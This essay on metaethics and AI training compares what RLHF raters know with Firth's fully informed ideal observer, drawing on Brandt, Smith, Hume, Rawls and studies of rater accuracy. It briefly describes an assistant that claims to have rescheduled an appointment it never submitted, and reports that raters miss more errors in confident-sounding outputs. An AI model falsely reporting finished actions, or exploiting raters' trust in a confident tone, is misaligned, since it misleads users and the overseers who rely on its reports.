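# What human raters of AI outputs know, compared with Firth's fully informed ideal observer

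## Ideal observers and the people who rate AI outputs

Ideal observer theory is a view in metaethics, the philosophical study of what moral statements mean and what could make them true. It holds that a moral statement is true when an imaginary judge who is fully informed and impartial would react in a certain way to the thing in question. The American philosopher Roderick Firth set out the best-known version in his 1952 article "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer".

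Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also rely on the reactions of judges. These judges are people, usually called raters, annotators or labellers, who are paid to compare a model's outputs. The company then trains the model to produce more of the kind of output the raters preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters know much less than Firth's observer, who knows every non-ethical fact, and what they don't know can determine which output they choose.

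### A single comparison

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, and has hurt his back, and asks whether he can take ibuprofen. The model generates two answers, and a rater has to choose between them. Answer A is four friendly lines saying yes, at the dose on the packet, with food, for a few days. Answer B is longer and less pleasant to read. It warns that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril and strain the kidneys, especially in people who also take a diuretic (a "water tablet"), and advises him to try paracetamol or ask a pharmacist.

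The rater sees the man's question, both answers, and a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". She has the company's written instructions, and the form may have room for notes. She doesn't know how old the man is, what state his kidneys are in, or whether he takes a diuretic, because he didn't mention it and nobody asked. Unless she knows some pharmacology, she can't tell whether the warning in B is sound or the model made it up. She will never learn what he took or how he was a week later.

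Suppose she prefers A because it answers the question and B seems fussy. If she then learned that the man takes a diuretic every morning, she would probably switch to B. This is a verdict-changing fact, meaning one that would change which output a rater prefers if she learned it. Her ignorance does harm only when it covers a fact of this kind. The brand of ibuprofen, for example, would make no difference to her choice.

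### Firth's ideal observer

Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* quotes Firth's summary of his analysis. To apply an ethical word to x is to say that "any ideal observer would react to x in such and such a way" under suitable conditions. So saying it was wrong to give the man answer A would mean, roughly, that any ideal observer would disapprove of giving it to him.

Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, states explicitly that on this theory an action is right because an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer does not detect a rightness that was already there. No ideal observer has to exist, because the claim is about how one would react, just as calling a glass fragile is a claim about what would happen if someone dropped it.

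One attraction of the theory is that it allows a whole society to be wrong about an action, since its members' actual reactions don't set the standard. Kawall also reproduces a list of the theory's merits that Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, drew up in the 1950s. Two of them concern information. The theory explains why people value advice from someone knowledgeable and impartial, and why they give up old moral opinions that they come to blame on ignorance.

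*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) lists the six characteristics that Firth gave his observer. It is omniscient about non-ethical facts and omnipercipient, meaning it can picture and use all that information at once. It is disinterested, with no stake in the outcome and no favourites. It is dispassionate, so it is not swayed by anger or affection towards anyone in the case. It is consistent, so it reacts the same way to similar cases. In every other respect it is normal.

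Firth's full-information condition is omniscience about non-ethical facts, which a rater with two texts and a scale plainly lacks. He required every such fact, not just the relevant ones, because deciding which are relevant would already involve a moral judgement. Omnipercipience also concerns information. A rater might learn that the man risks kidney failure and still lack the vivid idea that Firth's observer would have of what dialysis does to a person's week. Raters surely fall short on the remaining four characteristics as well, because they get bored, have favourites and contradict themselves. More facts about lisinopril would not fix those failings, so the shortage of information is a separate problem with its own possible remedies.

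Firth wrote that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God", and critics have objected to this. Giubilini and Savulescu cite Harrison's complaint that nothing in existence fits the description. Ben-Moshe objects that people have no clear access to the reactions of so remote a judge and no clear reason to obey them. Kawall replies to the worry about access that the theory supplies a standard for moral judgements and leaves open how people should arrive at them. People need only predict the observer's reactions reliably, which they can do without sharing its viewpoint, much as someone without echolocation can predict what a bat will do. He thinks people can get the information they need in a broad range of cases. That depends on their being able to find out about the situation in front of them, and the rater in the example cannot ask the man anything.

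### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large body of human writing. Such a model tends to reproduce whatever the writing contained, abuse and error included. Raters come in because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, it is also much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the process into four steps, from the raters' rankings to the final training. With the material that raters work on put in front, it runs like this:

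1. Someone supplies a prompt. In some set-ups the rater writes it herself, in conversation with the model.
2. The model generates two or more outputs to that prompt. Developers prefer to use the model they are training, or a close relative, because different models have different habits.
3. A rater compares the outputs on some criterion, such as which is more helpful or less harmful, and marks her choice.
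4. If several raters judged the same outputs, the company combines their verdicts, for instance by majority.
5. The company fits a reward model to the comparisons. This second model takes any output, including one that no rater ever saw, and gives it a score.
6. The company adjusts the language model, through reinforcement learning, so that it produces higher-scoring outputs more often.

Some newer methods, most commonly direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

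A little mathematics makes step 5 clearer. In the usual approach, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model gives output A a score r(A) and output B a score r(B), and the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Fitting finds the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. If seven raters in ten preferred the friendly answer about ibuprofen, fitting on that comparison alone would push the gap towards ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in its favour. The diuretic can affect this calculation only if it changed some rater's choice.

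Two more features of the process limit what we can learn from a score. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an output on a scale of five or eight points. Lambert reports that developers who used the eight-point scale then reduced each rating to a choice of one output over the other, so a strong preference and a faint one count the same. He also stresses that the preferred output is only better than the alternatives the rater saw, and every output shown may be wrong.

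### Human raters and AI graders in 2026

Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert's sample contract, which he treats as small, costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and developers may discard much of the early data because of its poor quality. Partly for this reason, many teams new to RLHF don't use human raters. They use AI feedback, in which a language model compares the outputs, or a reward model that someone else has built.

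For some tasks, no person needs to compare the outputs. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can mark the output that reaches it as the better one. A program can also check whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g, as instructed. No program could settle the ibuprofen comparison that way, because the better answer depends on the man who asked.

The large laboratories still use human raters. Anthropic writes in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model and its safety tests, that it hires workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training material, along with text generated by other AI models and chats that users let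 the company keep, including those they rated with a thumbs button. The summary does not separate human from machine verdicts in the preference data, which is normal for the industry. Lambert, whose book covers practice up to 2026, writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He reports that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models, and he expects the share of AI feedback to grow.

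Human raters therefore still shape leading models in 2026, though nobody outside the laboratories can say by how much. Machine graders solve only part of the information problem. A language model that grades the two answers may well be more accurate about pharmacology than the rater, but it is given the same two texts and also lacks information about what medicines the man has at home. Somebody also has to decide whether its verdicts are good enough to train on, which again raises the question of what makes any judge's verdict good enough.

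### Why raters need a standard

By itself, a rater's choice is only a fact about the rater. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) criticises Delphi, a model that outputs moral verdicts on short descriptions of actions. It considers a case where 70% of annotators believe that an action is right and 30% believe that it is wrong. That split doesn't tell anyone how a machine should act unless someone explains why the annotators' view should count. Coyne makes a similar complaint about RLHF, whose designers rarely say whether they mean the judgements to serve as an extension of their own views, as evidence, or as decisions with some authority.

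One explanation, from ideal observer theory, is that a rater's judgement is worth following to the extent that it reliably matches an ideal observer's. On this view, what the two groups of raters knew matters more than how many were in each. If the three raters in ten who preferred the cautious answer were the ones who realised that the man might take a diuretic, the minority is the better guide, and a majority vote in step 4 discards what they knew.

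The comparison is also useful to someone who rejects Firth's metaethics. Ben-Moshe distinguishes the idea that the reactions of well-placed judges constitute what is right from the idea that they are merely evidence of it. A philosopher who believes in moral facts independent of any judge can accept the second idea, and judges who lack information still provide worse evidence. The comparison doesn't depend on omniscience, either. Ben-Moshe himself prefers the impartial spectator of the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith, a figure whom real people can construct from their dealings with one another. Smith's spectator is also well informed, and people need to imagine him partly because the bystanders they actually meet may not know the relevant facts. Kawall reports that theories in this family commonly require at least full information about the case. Any of these standards would require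 the judge to know about the diuretic.

Some comparisons that raters make have little to do with ethics. Choosing the funnier of two limericks is a matter of taste, although philosophers have also proposed ideal observer accounts of aesthetic qualities. Firth's condition of full information applies most directly when a rater judges which output would do more harm or serve the user better, because those judgments depend on facts about the world that she may not know.

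Giubilini and Savulescu connected Firth's ideal observer to AI before RLHF became routine. They started with a shopper who cares about animal welfare but has no time to find out which eggs are truly free range. They proposed an artificial adviser that would gather the facts and apply the shopper's own principles to them, helping people come closer to being ideal observers. In RLHF, the machine instead learns from people's judgements, so gaps in those people's knowledge are passed on to it.

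Laboratories can make raters better informed by attaching search results to an output, having another AI system criticise it, or hiring doctors to rate medical answers. It is unclear whether these measures can supply all the facts that would change raters' verdicts, or whether some are unavailable to anyone judging an answer from its text alone.

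## What Firth's full-information condition requires

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, Firth drew his observer's characteristics from how people ordinarily settle moral questions and whose judgement they trust. Much of this depends on knowledge. A woman whose two friends are divorcing may refuse to say who behaved worse because she has heard only one side. If two people are equally fair and calm, but one knows more about what happened, most of us would prefer that person's opinion.

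Firth's observer is at the top of this ranking. If more knowledge of the facts makes a better judge, other things being equal, then the best possible judge knows all of them. But the step from "more" to "all" needs a defence, because people ordinarily give credit only for knowledge that bears on the case. Knowing the names of Jupiter's moons, for example, would not make people trust the woman's view of the divorce more.

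### Why every fact, and not only the relevant ones

Firth requires the ideal observer to be omniscient because he thought that requiring knowledge of only the relevant facts would make the definition circular. He argued that calling a fact irrelevant to whether an act is right amounts to saying that an ideal observer would react to the act in the same way with or without knowing it. The meaning of "relevant" therefore already depends on the ideal observer, so it can't be used to define one or to settle which facts the observer must know. An omniscient observer avoids this problem by knowing whatever turns out to be relevant.

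The short version of this argument is that picking out the relevant facts would already take a moral judgement. That is fair, since a claim about relevance is itself a claim about an ideal observer's reactions. But Firth's own argument is about definition, and it would hold even if everyone agreed about which facts mattered in every case. He would no longer need omniscience, though, if someone could pick out the relevant facts without mentioning the ideal observer.

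In a 1955 comment on Firth's article, Brandt tried to specify which facts an ideal observer needs to know. He began with a person who is disinterested, dispassionate and otherwise normal, and left open what that person knows. The facts needed are those that would affect the person's moral reaction if he became vividly aware of them. An ideal observer is such a person who also knows those facts.

Firth replied in the same year that a fact may leave someone's reaction unchanged only because he doesn't know some other fact. He imagined an observer who knows that a man and a woman are not married but doesn't know that they are engaged. When the observer learns that the man has married someone else, his reaction doesn't change, because as far as he knows nobody has broken a promise. By Brandt's test the marriage is irrelevant, even though it broke the man's promise.

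The same thing can happen to a rater. Suppose neither answer about ibuprofen had mentioned diuretics. If the rater learned only that the man takes a diuretic every morning, she would probably still prefer the friendly answer, because she doesn't know that combining the two drugs can harm the kidneys. If she learned only about the kidney risk, she would probably keep her choice too, because she would have no reason to think he takes a diuretic. If she learned both facts, she would switch. A company that tested facts one at a time to see which changed raters' choices would conclude that neither was a verdict-changing fact.

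A small change repairs Brandt's test. Write K for the facts that a disinterested, dispassionate and normal judge already knows, f for a further fact, and R(K) for the reaction she has when she knows exactly K. Firth's point is that R(K + f) can equal R(K) for one choice of K although f is plainly relevant. So let f count as relevant if

R(K + f) ≠ R(K) for at least one set K of true facts.

The marriage now passes, because it changes the reaction of a judge who knows about the engagement. Nobody could carry out this test in practice, since even with only twenty facts, each has 2^19, or 524,288, possible backgrounds to try it against. But a definition doesn't have to be a usable procedure, and this one picks out the relevant facts without mentioning an ideal observer, so it avoids the circularity that worried Firth.

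The repaired test also shows that omniscience does no harm. If we remove the irrelevant facts from what Firth's observer knows, one at a time, then by definition no single removal changes the reaction. An observer who knows only the relevant facts therefore reacts exactly as the omniscient one does, at least if the number of facts is finite. So anyone measuring a rater against Firth's standard can ignore the irrelevant facts she doesn't know, such as facts about the moons of Jupiter. It is hard to tell which of the facts she doesn't know are relevant, and her present choices are a poor guide to that.

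### What counts as a non-ethical fact

Besides physical circumstances, non-ethical facts include what people believe, want and feel, what they have said to one another, and, in Firth's description, the consequences of every act open to someone in the situation. So the observer would know what the man with the bad back would do after reading each answer, and what state his kidneys would be in a month later. In Firth's example, it is a non-ethical fact that the man had promised to marry the woman, but an ethical fact that he wronged her by marrying someone else.

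Firth left ethical facts out of what the observer must know to avoid another circle. On his theory, an act is wrong because an ideal observer would disapprove of it. If the observer first had to know which acts are wrong, then "wrong" would mean whatever someone who knows what is wrong would disapprove of. A slave-owner and an abolitionist could both accept that definition and be no closer to agreement. Ben-Moshe states the general rule that theories of this kind may not define the judge's qualifying conditions in terms of getting the right results. Firth's observer could still learn that an act was wrong by noticing its own disapproval.

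Some descriptions combine ethical and non-ethical claims. A rater who marks an answer as condescending is reporting partly how it would make the reader feel and partly that nobody should write to the reader like that. A full list of the non-ethical facts would include only the part about the reader's feelings.

### Omnipercipience

Someone can know that another person is suffering but have almost no idea what the suffering is like. Firth thought this ignorance made the first person a worse judge. Here too he appealed to what people already believe. He noted that moralists have often blamed crimes on a lack of imagination. Some of them also think we neglect strangers partly because we can't picture their joys and sorrows as vividly as those of a brother or sister.

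Firth also requires the observer to be omnipercipient, which means it must picture all the facts, and the consequences of every possible act, "just as vividly as he would if he were actually perceiving them all". Firth granted that the observer's imagination is closely related to its omniscience, but real people can know facts without imagining them vividly. A neurologist who has never had a migraine may know many more facts about migraines than her patient does and still take them less seriously.

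A critic could object that a judge who already cares about people doesn't need to imagine their experiences. A son who can't stand opera buys his mother tickets because he knows she loves it, and he wouldn't choose a better present if he could imagine loving it himself. On this view, the judge needs accurate information about how good or bad an experience is for the person who has it, and imagination is only the usual way people come to care.

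This is a good objection to making a benevolent judge omnipercipient, but Firth didn't define his observer as benevolent. Apart from the characteristics he lists, the observer is simply normal, and the philosopher Richard Henson complained in 1956 that he saw no reason to think such a being would approve of people being happy. Imagination may lead a normal person from knowing about a stranger's pain to minding it, but it can't guarantee this, because a vivid imagination would only make a cruel person better at cruelty.

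### A promise about a care home

A question that doesn't involve pharmacology shows what each condition contributes. A woman tells a chatbot that her father has dementia and that eight years ago she promised never to put him in a home. He now wanders the house at night, and she hasn't slept properly for a year. She asks whether it would be wrong to break the promise. In answer A, the model advises her to keep it and describes how to hire a night carer. In answer B, the model suggests that neither of them could have foreseen this when she made the promise, and explains how to choose a good home.

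Firth's observer would know a great deal that the woman left out. It would know what she said to her father and whether he remembers it. It would also know how each choice would turn out. Perhaps he would fall on the stairs in March if he had a night carer, or be frightened for five weeks in the home and then settle. Because the rater is judging which answer the model should give, the observer would also know how the woman would react to each one. She may already have signed the papers, in which case answer A would only make her miserable.

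If someone gave a rater all of this as a list, she would read two short phrases, that the father will be frightened for five weeks and that the daughter has been exhausted for a year, and would have to weigh one against the other. A rater who has nursed a parent will know how hard a year of broken nights is, and a rater who hasn't may pass over it. Probably neither has much idea of what it is like to wake in a strange room and not know why you are there. Omnipercipience would give them that understanding, which they couldn't get from a longer list.

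Two judges who met both conditions could still disagree if only one of them thinks that a promise to a parent outweighs a great deal of hardship. Firth relies on the observer's other characteristics, including its normality, to produce one reaction. Other defenders of ideal observers have been less confident. Ben-Moshe quotes the philosopher Thomas Carson, who held that if ideal observers would agree about only some moral issues, the theory falls between objectivism and relativism. In Kawall's version, an act is right if an omniscient and virtuous observer would approve of it, and he accepts that this requires a separate account of the virtues. So better-informed raters should disagree less when their disagreements come from ignorance, but they might still disagree about the care home.

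### Can anyone know how such an observer would react?

A standard that nobody can consult may seem useless. Ben-Moshe cites Brandt's 1955 comments on Firth as an example of this worry. In 1991, the feminist philosopher Donna Haraway dismissed the idea of a fully informed viewpoint as "the god-trick of seeing everything from nowhere".

Geoffrey Sayre-McCord gave a detailed version of the objection in 1994, in a study of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. He presented it as a concern behind Hume's theory and didn't press it as his own. According to the objection, we can't take up the ideal observer's position because we lack its mind and its knowledge. We can't predict its reactions either, because they depend on subtle and long-term effects that we don't know about. And if two people disagree about the effects of someone's character, they will disagree in the same way about what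 an ideal observer would think of it, so the observer can't serve as a common standard.

Two raters who disagree about whether the warning about kidneys is sound will also disagree about which answer an ideal observer would prefer. A company could therefore tell its raters to "choose as an ideal observer would" and get the same choices as before.

Linda Zagzebski argued in a 2004 book that we can guess at the observer's response only to the extent that we think we come near its standpoint ourselves. We can become more impartial by trying, but we can't become omniscient that way, and it is hard even to imagine how we would respond if we were.

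Kawall replies that people need only predict the observer's reactions reliably. He adds that other moral theories are no easier to apply. Utilitarians often can't tell what an act will lead to, and Kantians can struggle to tell which maxims could serve as universal laws. He thinks any plausible theory will leave some cases we can't resolve.

Kawall then distinguishes two ways in which an omniscient observer might know something that changes its verdict and that we would miss. In the first, the fact is bizarre. For all anyone can prove, the observer's reaction to a white lie might depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. Kawall compares this to the evil demon that philosophers imagine deceiving us about everything, which nobody can rule out and nobody has reason to believe in. As evidence he offers Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and set up a house for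 homeless people in New York in 1933. She was knowledgeable and good, and nothing suggests that she considered the motion of comets. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Day couldn't have learned most remote facts, so her example can't show how she would have reacted to them. Still, it seems to be up to anyone who thinks that comets matter to explain why.

The fact might also be ordinary but hidden, such as an unforeseeable consequence or a skilled liar's real motive. Kawall concedes that people may then be unable to know how the observer would react, but he attributes this to human limitations and argues that such cases are not typical.

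A mother who wonders whether her son is lying can look at him, call his teacher or wait a day. A rater who spends her day comparing answers to strangers' medical questions normally has no such ways to find out more, a situation Kawall treats as the exception.

A critic might ask how we could know that we had predicted the observer correctly. Kawall replies that most philosophers of knowledge no longer demand certainty. Most have also given up the principle that knowing something requires knowing that you know it, since that would require knowing that you know that you know it, and so on without end. This reply protects the claim that people have moral knowledge, but it is less help to a company deciding whose judgements to train on. To find out which raters are reliable, the company needs some check on their choices besides the choices themselves.

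Finally, Kawall distinguishes right acts from justified ones. An act is justified if it was appropriate given what the person could have known, so someone who takes proper care but does the wrong thing because of strange circumstances is not to blame. Someone can also do the right thing and deserve no praise for it. Kawall's example is a lunatic who tries to poison a village by putting fluoride in its water supply, and happens to add the ideal amount for healthy teeth.

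A rater who reads both ibuprofen answers carefully and prefers the friendly one may be justified in the same sense. A rater who prefers the cautious answer because she always picks the longer one makes the better choice but deserves no credit for it. The company records only their choices, so the reward model will be fitted to the careful rater's mistake in the same way as to the other rater's lucky choice.

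### Standards that ask for less

Some philosophers keep the idea of a well-placed judge but require the judge to have less information. In Brandt's *Ethical Theory* (1959), "x is better than y" means that anyone would prefer x to y if they were "fully informed and vividly imaginative" about the two, impartial, calm and otherwise normal. If x and y are two AI outputs, this describes an ideal rater.

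The judge has to be informed only about x and y, so she can be ignorant of everything unconnected with them, but she still has a lot to know. Being fully informed about two medical answers means knowing whether their claims are true and what would happen to the man after he read each one. Ben-Moshe notes that Brandt mainly wanted a standard of correctness for moral judgements, whereas Firth wanted to analyse what moral words mean. A company could therefore use Brandt's formula as a test for its raters without adopting any theory of what "better" means.

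Adam Smith's impartial spectator needs to know about the situation and the people in it. Ben-Moshe is slightly imprecise about how much it must know, calling the spectator "well-informed" in one place and its point of view "fully informed" in another.

The spectator does have to know how things look to each person concerned. Smith distinguished imagining yourself in someone else's situation from imagining being that person in it. A healthy rater who imagines herself in a care home may imagine being bored, which tells her little about how the home looks to a man with dementia. Ben-Moshe argues that the spectator can overcome its own society's prejudices only by considering everyone the act affects. For the rater, that might include a teenage son the daughter never mentioned.

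People construct the spectator from long experience of judging one another, but a rater can't learn much from that experience about a stranger who has written a single message.

The general point of view, the standard that Sayre-McCord finds in Hume, requires less knowledge of the particular case. The judge sets aside what actually happened and considers how a character like this one tends to affect the "narrow circle" of people around the person who has it. She doesn't need to know all the actual effects, or the usual effects on everybody. Hume was writing about people's characters, but the idea also applies to AI outputs. The rater would consider how people who take lisinopril and have a sore back usually fare after each kind of answer.

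There are reasons to ask a rater that question. The model will give similar answers to many people, and like the rater, it has no information about which of them take diuretics. She could also find evidence on the question in medical research, but she can't find out which medicines one particular man takes.

Kawall argues that defenders of the general point of view face a dilemma. If the judge uses only the information that people generally have, she will often be wrong. If she has to know the true tendencies, her position is hardly easier to reach than the ideal observer's, just as running at 100 km/h is hardly easier for a human being than running at 150. He also asks who decides how wide the narrow circle is, since for a politician it may cover a whole nation. For a popular chatbot, it might cover everyone who asks a similar question.

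In "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), John Rawls requires a competent judge to know what an average intelligent person can reasonably be expected to know about the world and the results of common actions. The judge must also know the particular facts of any case he judges and have a sympathetic understanding of the conflicting interests. Rawls wanted to identify people whose considered judgements could help in working out moral principles. He didn't think that the judge's reactions make anything right.

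A rater could have all the general knowledge that Rawls requires and still prefer the friendly answer, because average intelligent people don't know how ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril. She would also lack the particular facts of the case, as would a professor of pharmacology rating the same answers.

For the comparison of the two ibuprofen answers, the standards would require the following of a rater.

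| Standard | What she must know in general | What she must know about the man | What she must be able to imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | Every non-ethical fact | Everything, including what would happen to him after each answer | Every fact and consequence, vividly and all at once |
| Brandt's 1955 proposal | Any fact that would change her reaction | Any fact that would change her reaction | Those same facts, vividly |
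| Brandt's 1959 formula | Everything that bears on the two answers, including whether their claims are true | Everything about him that bears on the two answers, including the results of each | The two answers and their results, vividly |
| Smith's spectator, as Ben-Moshe reconstructs it | The relevant facts, free of misinformation | His circumstances, and how they look to him and to others affected | Being him, in his situation |
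| Hume's general point of view, as Sayre-McCord describes it | How each kind of answer tends to turn out for people like him and those close to them | Only enough to tell which group of people he belongs to | Enough to sympathise with the people affected |
| Rawls's competent judge | What an average intelligent person can reasonably be expected to know | The particular facts of his case | The interests that are in conflict |

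## What raters know when they compare two outputs

The facts a rater lacks that could change her choice between two outputs fall into four kinds, according to what she would have to do to learn them.

To learn the context of a question (who is asking, why, and what the model did before it answered), a rater would have to ask the user or read a log of the model's actions. To verify the claims in an answer, she would have to look them up. Domain knowledge, which lets an expert see which claims to doubt and what an answer has left out, can take years to acquire. To learn the consequences of an answer, she would have to wait until someone had acted on it.

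### Comparisons that need few facts

Raters can make many comparisons without learning any of this. If a user asks for a summary of at most 100 words and one output has 300, the rater can see that it didn't follow the request. She can also see when an output refuses a harmless request, repeats itself or goes off topic.

Raters agree much more about whether a text refuses a reasonable request than about whether it is accurate. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked paid online crowdworkers to mark ten types of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 on refusals and 0.64 on factual errors.

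A rater needs little knowledge of the world to judge tone, but she can need to know a fact about the user. Suppose someone asks how to cancel his mother's phone contract. One output opens with a cheerful greeting, and the other goes straight to the steps. The rater might reasonably prefer the cheerful one, but she would switch if she knew that his mother had died the week before. Knowing the phone company probably wouldn't change her mind about the greeting.

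### Who is asking, and what the model did

People leave a lot out when they write to a chatbot. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used the model GPT-4o to sort 3,580 queries from five datasets that developers use to test language models, allowing several labels per query. GPT-4o labelled 18% as missing essential information, such as "What is the best team in the league?", 76% as open-ended, and about 27% as calling for one short answer, like the capital of France. The researchers also used three models to identify queries that needed more context, and all three picked out the same 1,881, just over half.

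For these queries, the researchers had language models invent the missing context as follow-up questions with answers, about nine per query on average. In one example, the query is "Is coffee good for you?" and the follow-up reveals that the user has hypertension. An answer about antioxidants and alertness might satisfy a judge who didn't know this, but it would be a poor answer for that user. The researchers had 251 people check a sample of the follow-up questions, and about 76% were considered important by a majority of the people who looked at them.

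The researchers then compared three pairs of models in three set-ups. In the first, neither the models nor the judges had the context. In the second, only the judges had it. In the third, both the models and the judges had it. For every pair and set-up, three people judged each of 100 examples, and five AI judges judged the full set of queries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won by majority vote, with the first-named model's share first. The rest were ties.

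| Models compared | Judges | Nobody has the context | Only the judges have it | Models and judges have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40 to 49 | 41 to 51 | 53 to 33 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | AI | 39 to 53 | 54 to 46 | 68 to 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59 to 38 | 46 to 36 | 56 to 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | AI | 47 to 47 | 45 to 55 | 75 to 24 |
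| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39 to 54 | 37 to 50 | 49 to 34 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | AI | 55 to 39 | 47 to 53 | 64 to 36 |

The first two columns of results best show how a rater's ignorance of the user affects judgments, because the models answered the same bare queries in both. With AI judges, the leading model changed between the columns for all three pairs, although Claude and Llama had been almost level. The instructions may explain part of this change, because the researchers told the AI judges with context to choose the answer that took more of it into account.

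The human raters' overall favourite didn't change for any pair, but the share of ties rose from 4% to 18% for Claude and Llama and from 7% to 13% for Gemma and Jamba. These results are less certain than the AI judges', because the percentages imply only 80 to 93 decided comparisons in each cell. The win rates would also stay the same if context moved ten verdicts towards GPT-4o and ten towards Gemini, so the table doesn't show how many verdicts the added facts changed.

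A little notation explains how context can matter a great deal to the user and still leave the rater's choice alone. Write u(A, c) for how well output A serves a user whose context is c. The rater's ignorance of c can change her verdict only if

u(A, c) − u(B, c)

is positive for some of the contexts the user might have and negative for others. A fact that makes both outputs worse by the same amount cancels out.

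Another query comes from someone making a pumpkin pie for the first time, and one of the follow-up questions is about dietary restrictions. Suppose the user can't eat gluten. If both outputs use ordinary pastry, she can't eat either pie, so learning this gives the rater no reason to choose differently. If one output mentions a gluten-free crust, the same fact could decide the comparison. People's verdicts may have moved towards ties in two of the three pairs because a model that knows nothing about the user tends to write a general answer, and two general answers often either both suit the user or both don't.

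Human raters' preferences changed most when the models had the context too. GPT-4o went from trailing Gemini by 9 points to leading by 20, and Gemma overtook Jamba. So telling raters about the user may achieve little if the outputs they compare don't take account of that user.

Raters may also imagine the wrong user. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's answers to queries without context suited different kinds of people. The answers seemed to best suit people from Western cultures, people with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Human ratings matched Gemini's moderately well for age (a correlation of 0.65) but poorly for income (0.28), so the income finding is weak. Most of the study's human judges came from the United States and Britain. A rater in either country who pictures a user like herself may not notice that an answer would be of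 little use to a farmer in Kenya.

One way to supply context is to let the person who asked the question choose between the answers. Lambert describes chat applications that show users two answers and record which one they pick. The man with the bad back knows he takes a diuretic but probably doesn't know that it matters, so he might also choose the friendly answer. Paid raters who write their own prompts also know what they meant by them. But Lambert mentions a question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers. A rater who does both may prefer the answer that agrees with her.

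A rater's knowledge of the model can be incomplete too. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to mark any text in which a chatbot offered to do something it couldn't, such as making a phone call. A rater who knew that the chatbot could only write could spot this by reading the text. Many current systems can search the web, edit files and fill in forms, so a rater can't tell from the text alone whether the model did what it claims.

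Suppose a user asks an assistant to move his dental appointment to Thursday. In output A, the assistant says it has done so. In output B, it says the booking form rejected Thursday and asks whether Friday would do. Most raters who see only these outputs would prefer A. If a log showed that the assistant never submitted the form in A, they would prefer B, because A would lead the user to turn up on the wrong day. A log showing only that the assistant had loaded the booking page twice would not change their preference for A. Researchers use the term partial observability for situations like this, where the rater sees only part of what the model did or of the state of the world.

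### Claims that nobody has checked

A rater could check many of the claims in an output if she had the time. When she doesn't, she has to rely on how believable they sound. Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. They used five language models to write 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In hidden instructions, they told the models to write some texts with authority, as if very knowledgeable, and others with caution and uncertainty, as if they didn't know the topic. A baseline group had no such instruction.

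Crowdworkers who hadn't seen the hidden instructions marked the errors in each text. The researchers also marked a sample of 300 texts and used their marks as gold labels, the answers treated as correct when measuring raters' accuracy. They left out texts in which the model refused the task. The table gives the percentage of texts in which each group found a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
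|---|---|---|
| Write confidently | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about one in eleven of the errors in the confident texts, about one in five in the baseline texts, and a little over half in the cautious texts. The crowdworkers and researchers also ranked the three kinds of text in opposite orders by number of errors. The researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious texts, which tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, but the crowdworkers found the most there.

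The crowdworkers also missed more inconsistencies in the confident texts, such as a summary that changed what the article said. They marked 2.6% of confident texts as inconsistent, while the researchers marked 19.3%. Raters can notice an error like that without searching the web, because the article was part of the prompt. A confident tone therefore seems to make people read less carefully as well as look up less.

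The researchers' figures come from a small sample. Their percentages match 14 texts out of 57, 12 out of 59 and 6 out of 48, so the differences between these three rates could partly be luck. In the first two rows, the gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers is too wide to be explained that way. The researchers accept that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023, so the error rates don't apply to current ones, and the tone effect may be larger or smaller with texts whose mistakes are harder to spot.

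The crowdworkers' instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google to look for inaccurate facts. But they earned £0.60 per pair of texts and a median of just over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes reading both texts and looking for seven types of error. Google's contractors also sometimes had as little as three minutes to check an answer from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by OSnews.

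Marking errors is also a different job from choosing the better output. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked a separate group to rate the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5, then estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing the request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters may not mind factual errors very much, or they may not have noticed them. In the second experiment, more assertive texts got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, although the researchers point out that better texts may simply seem more assertive.

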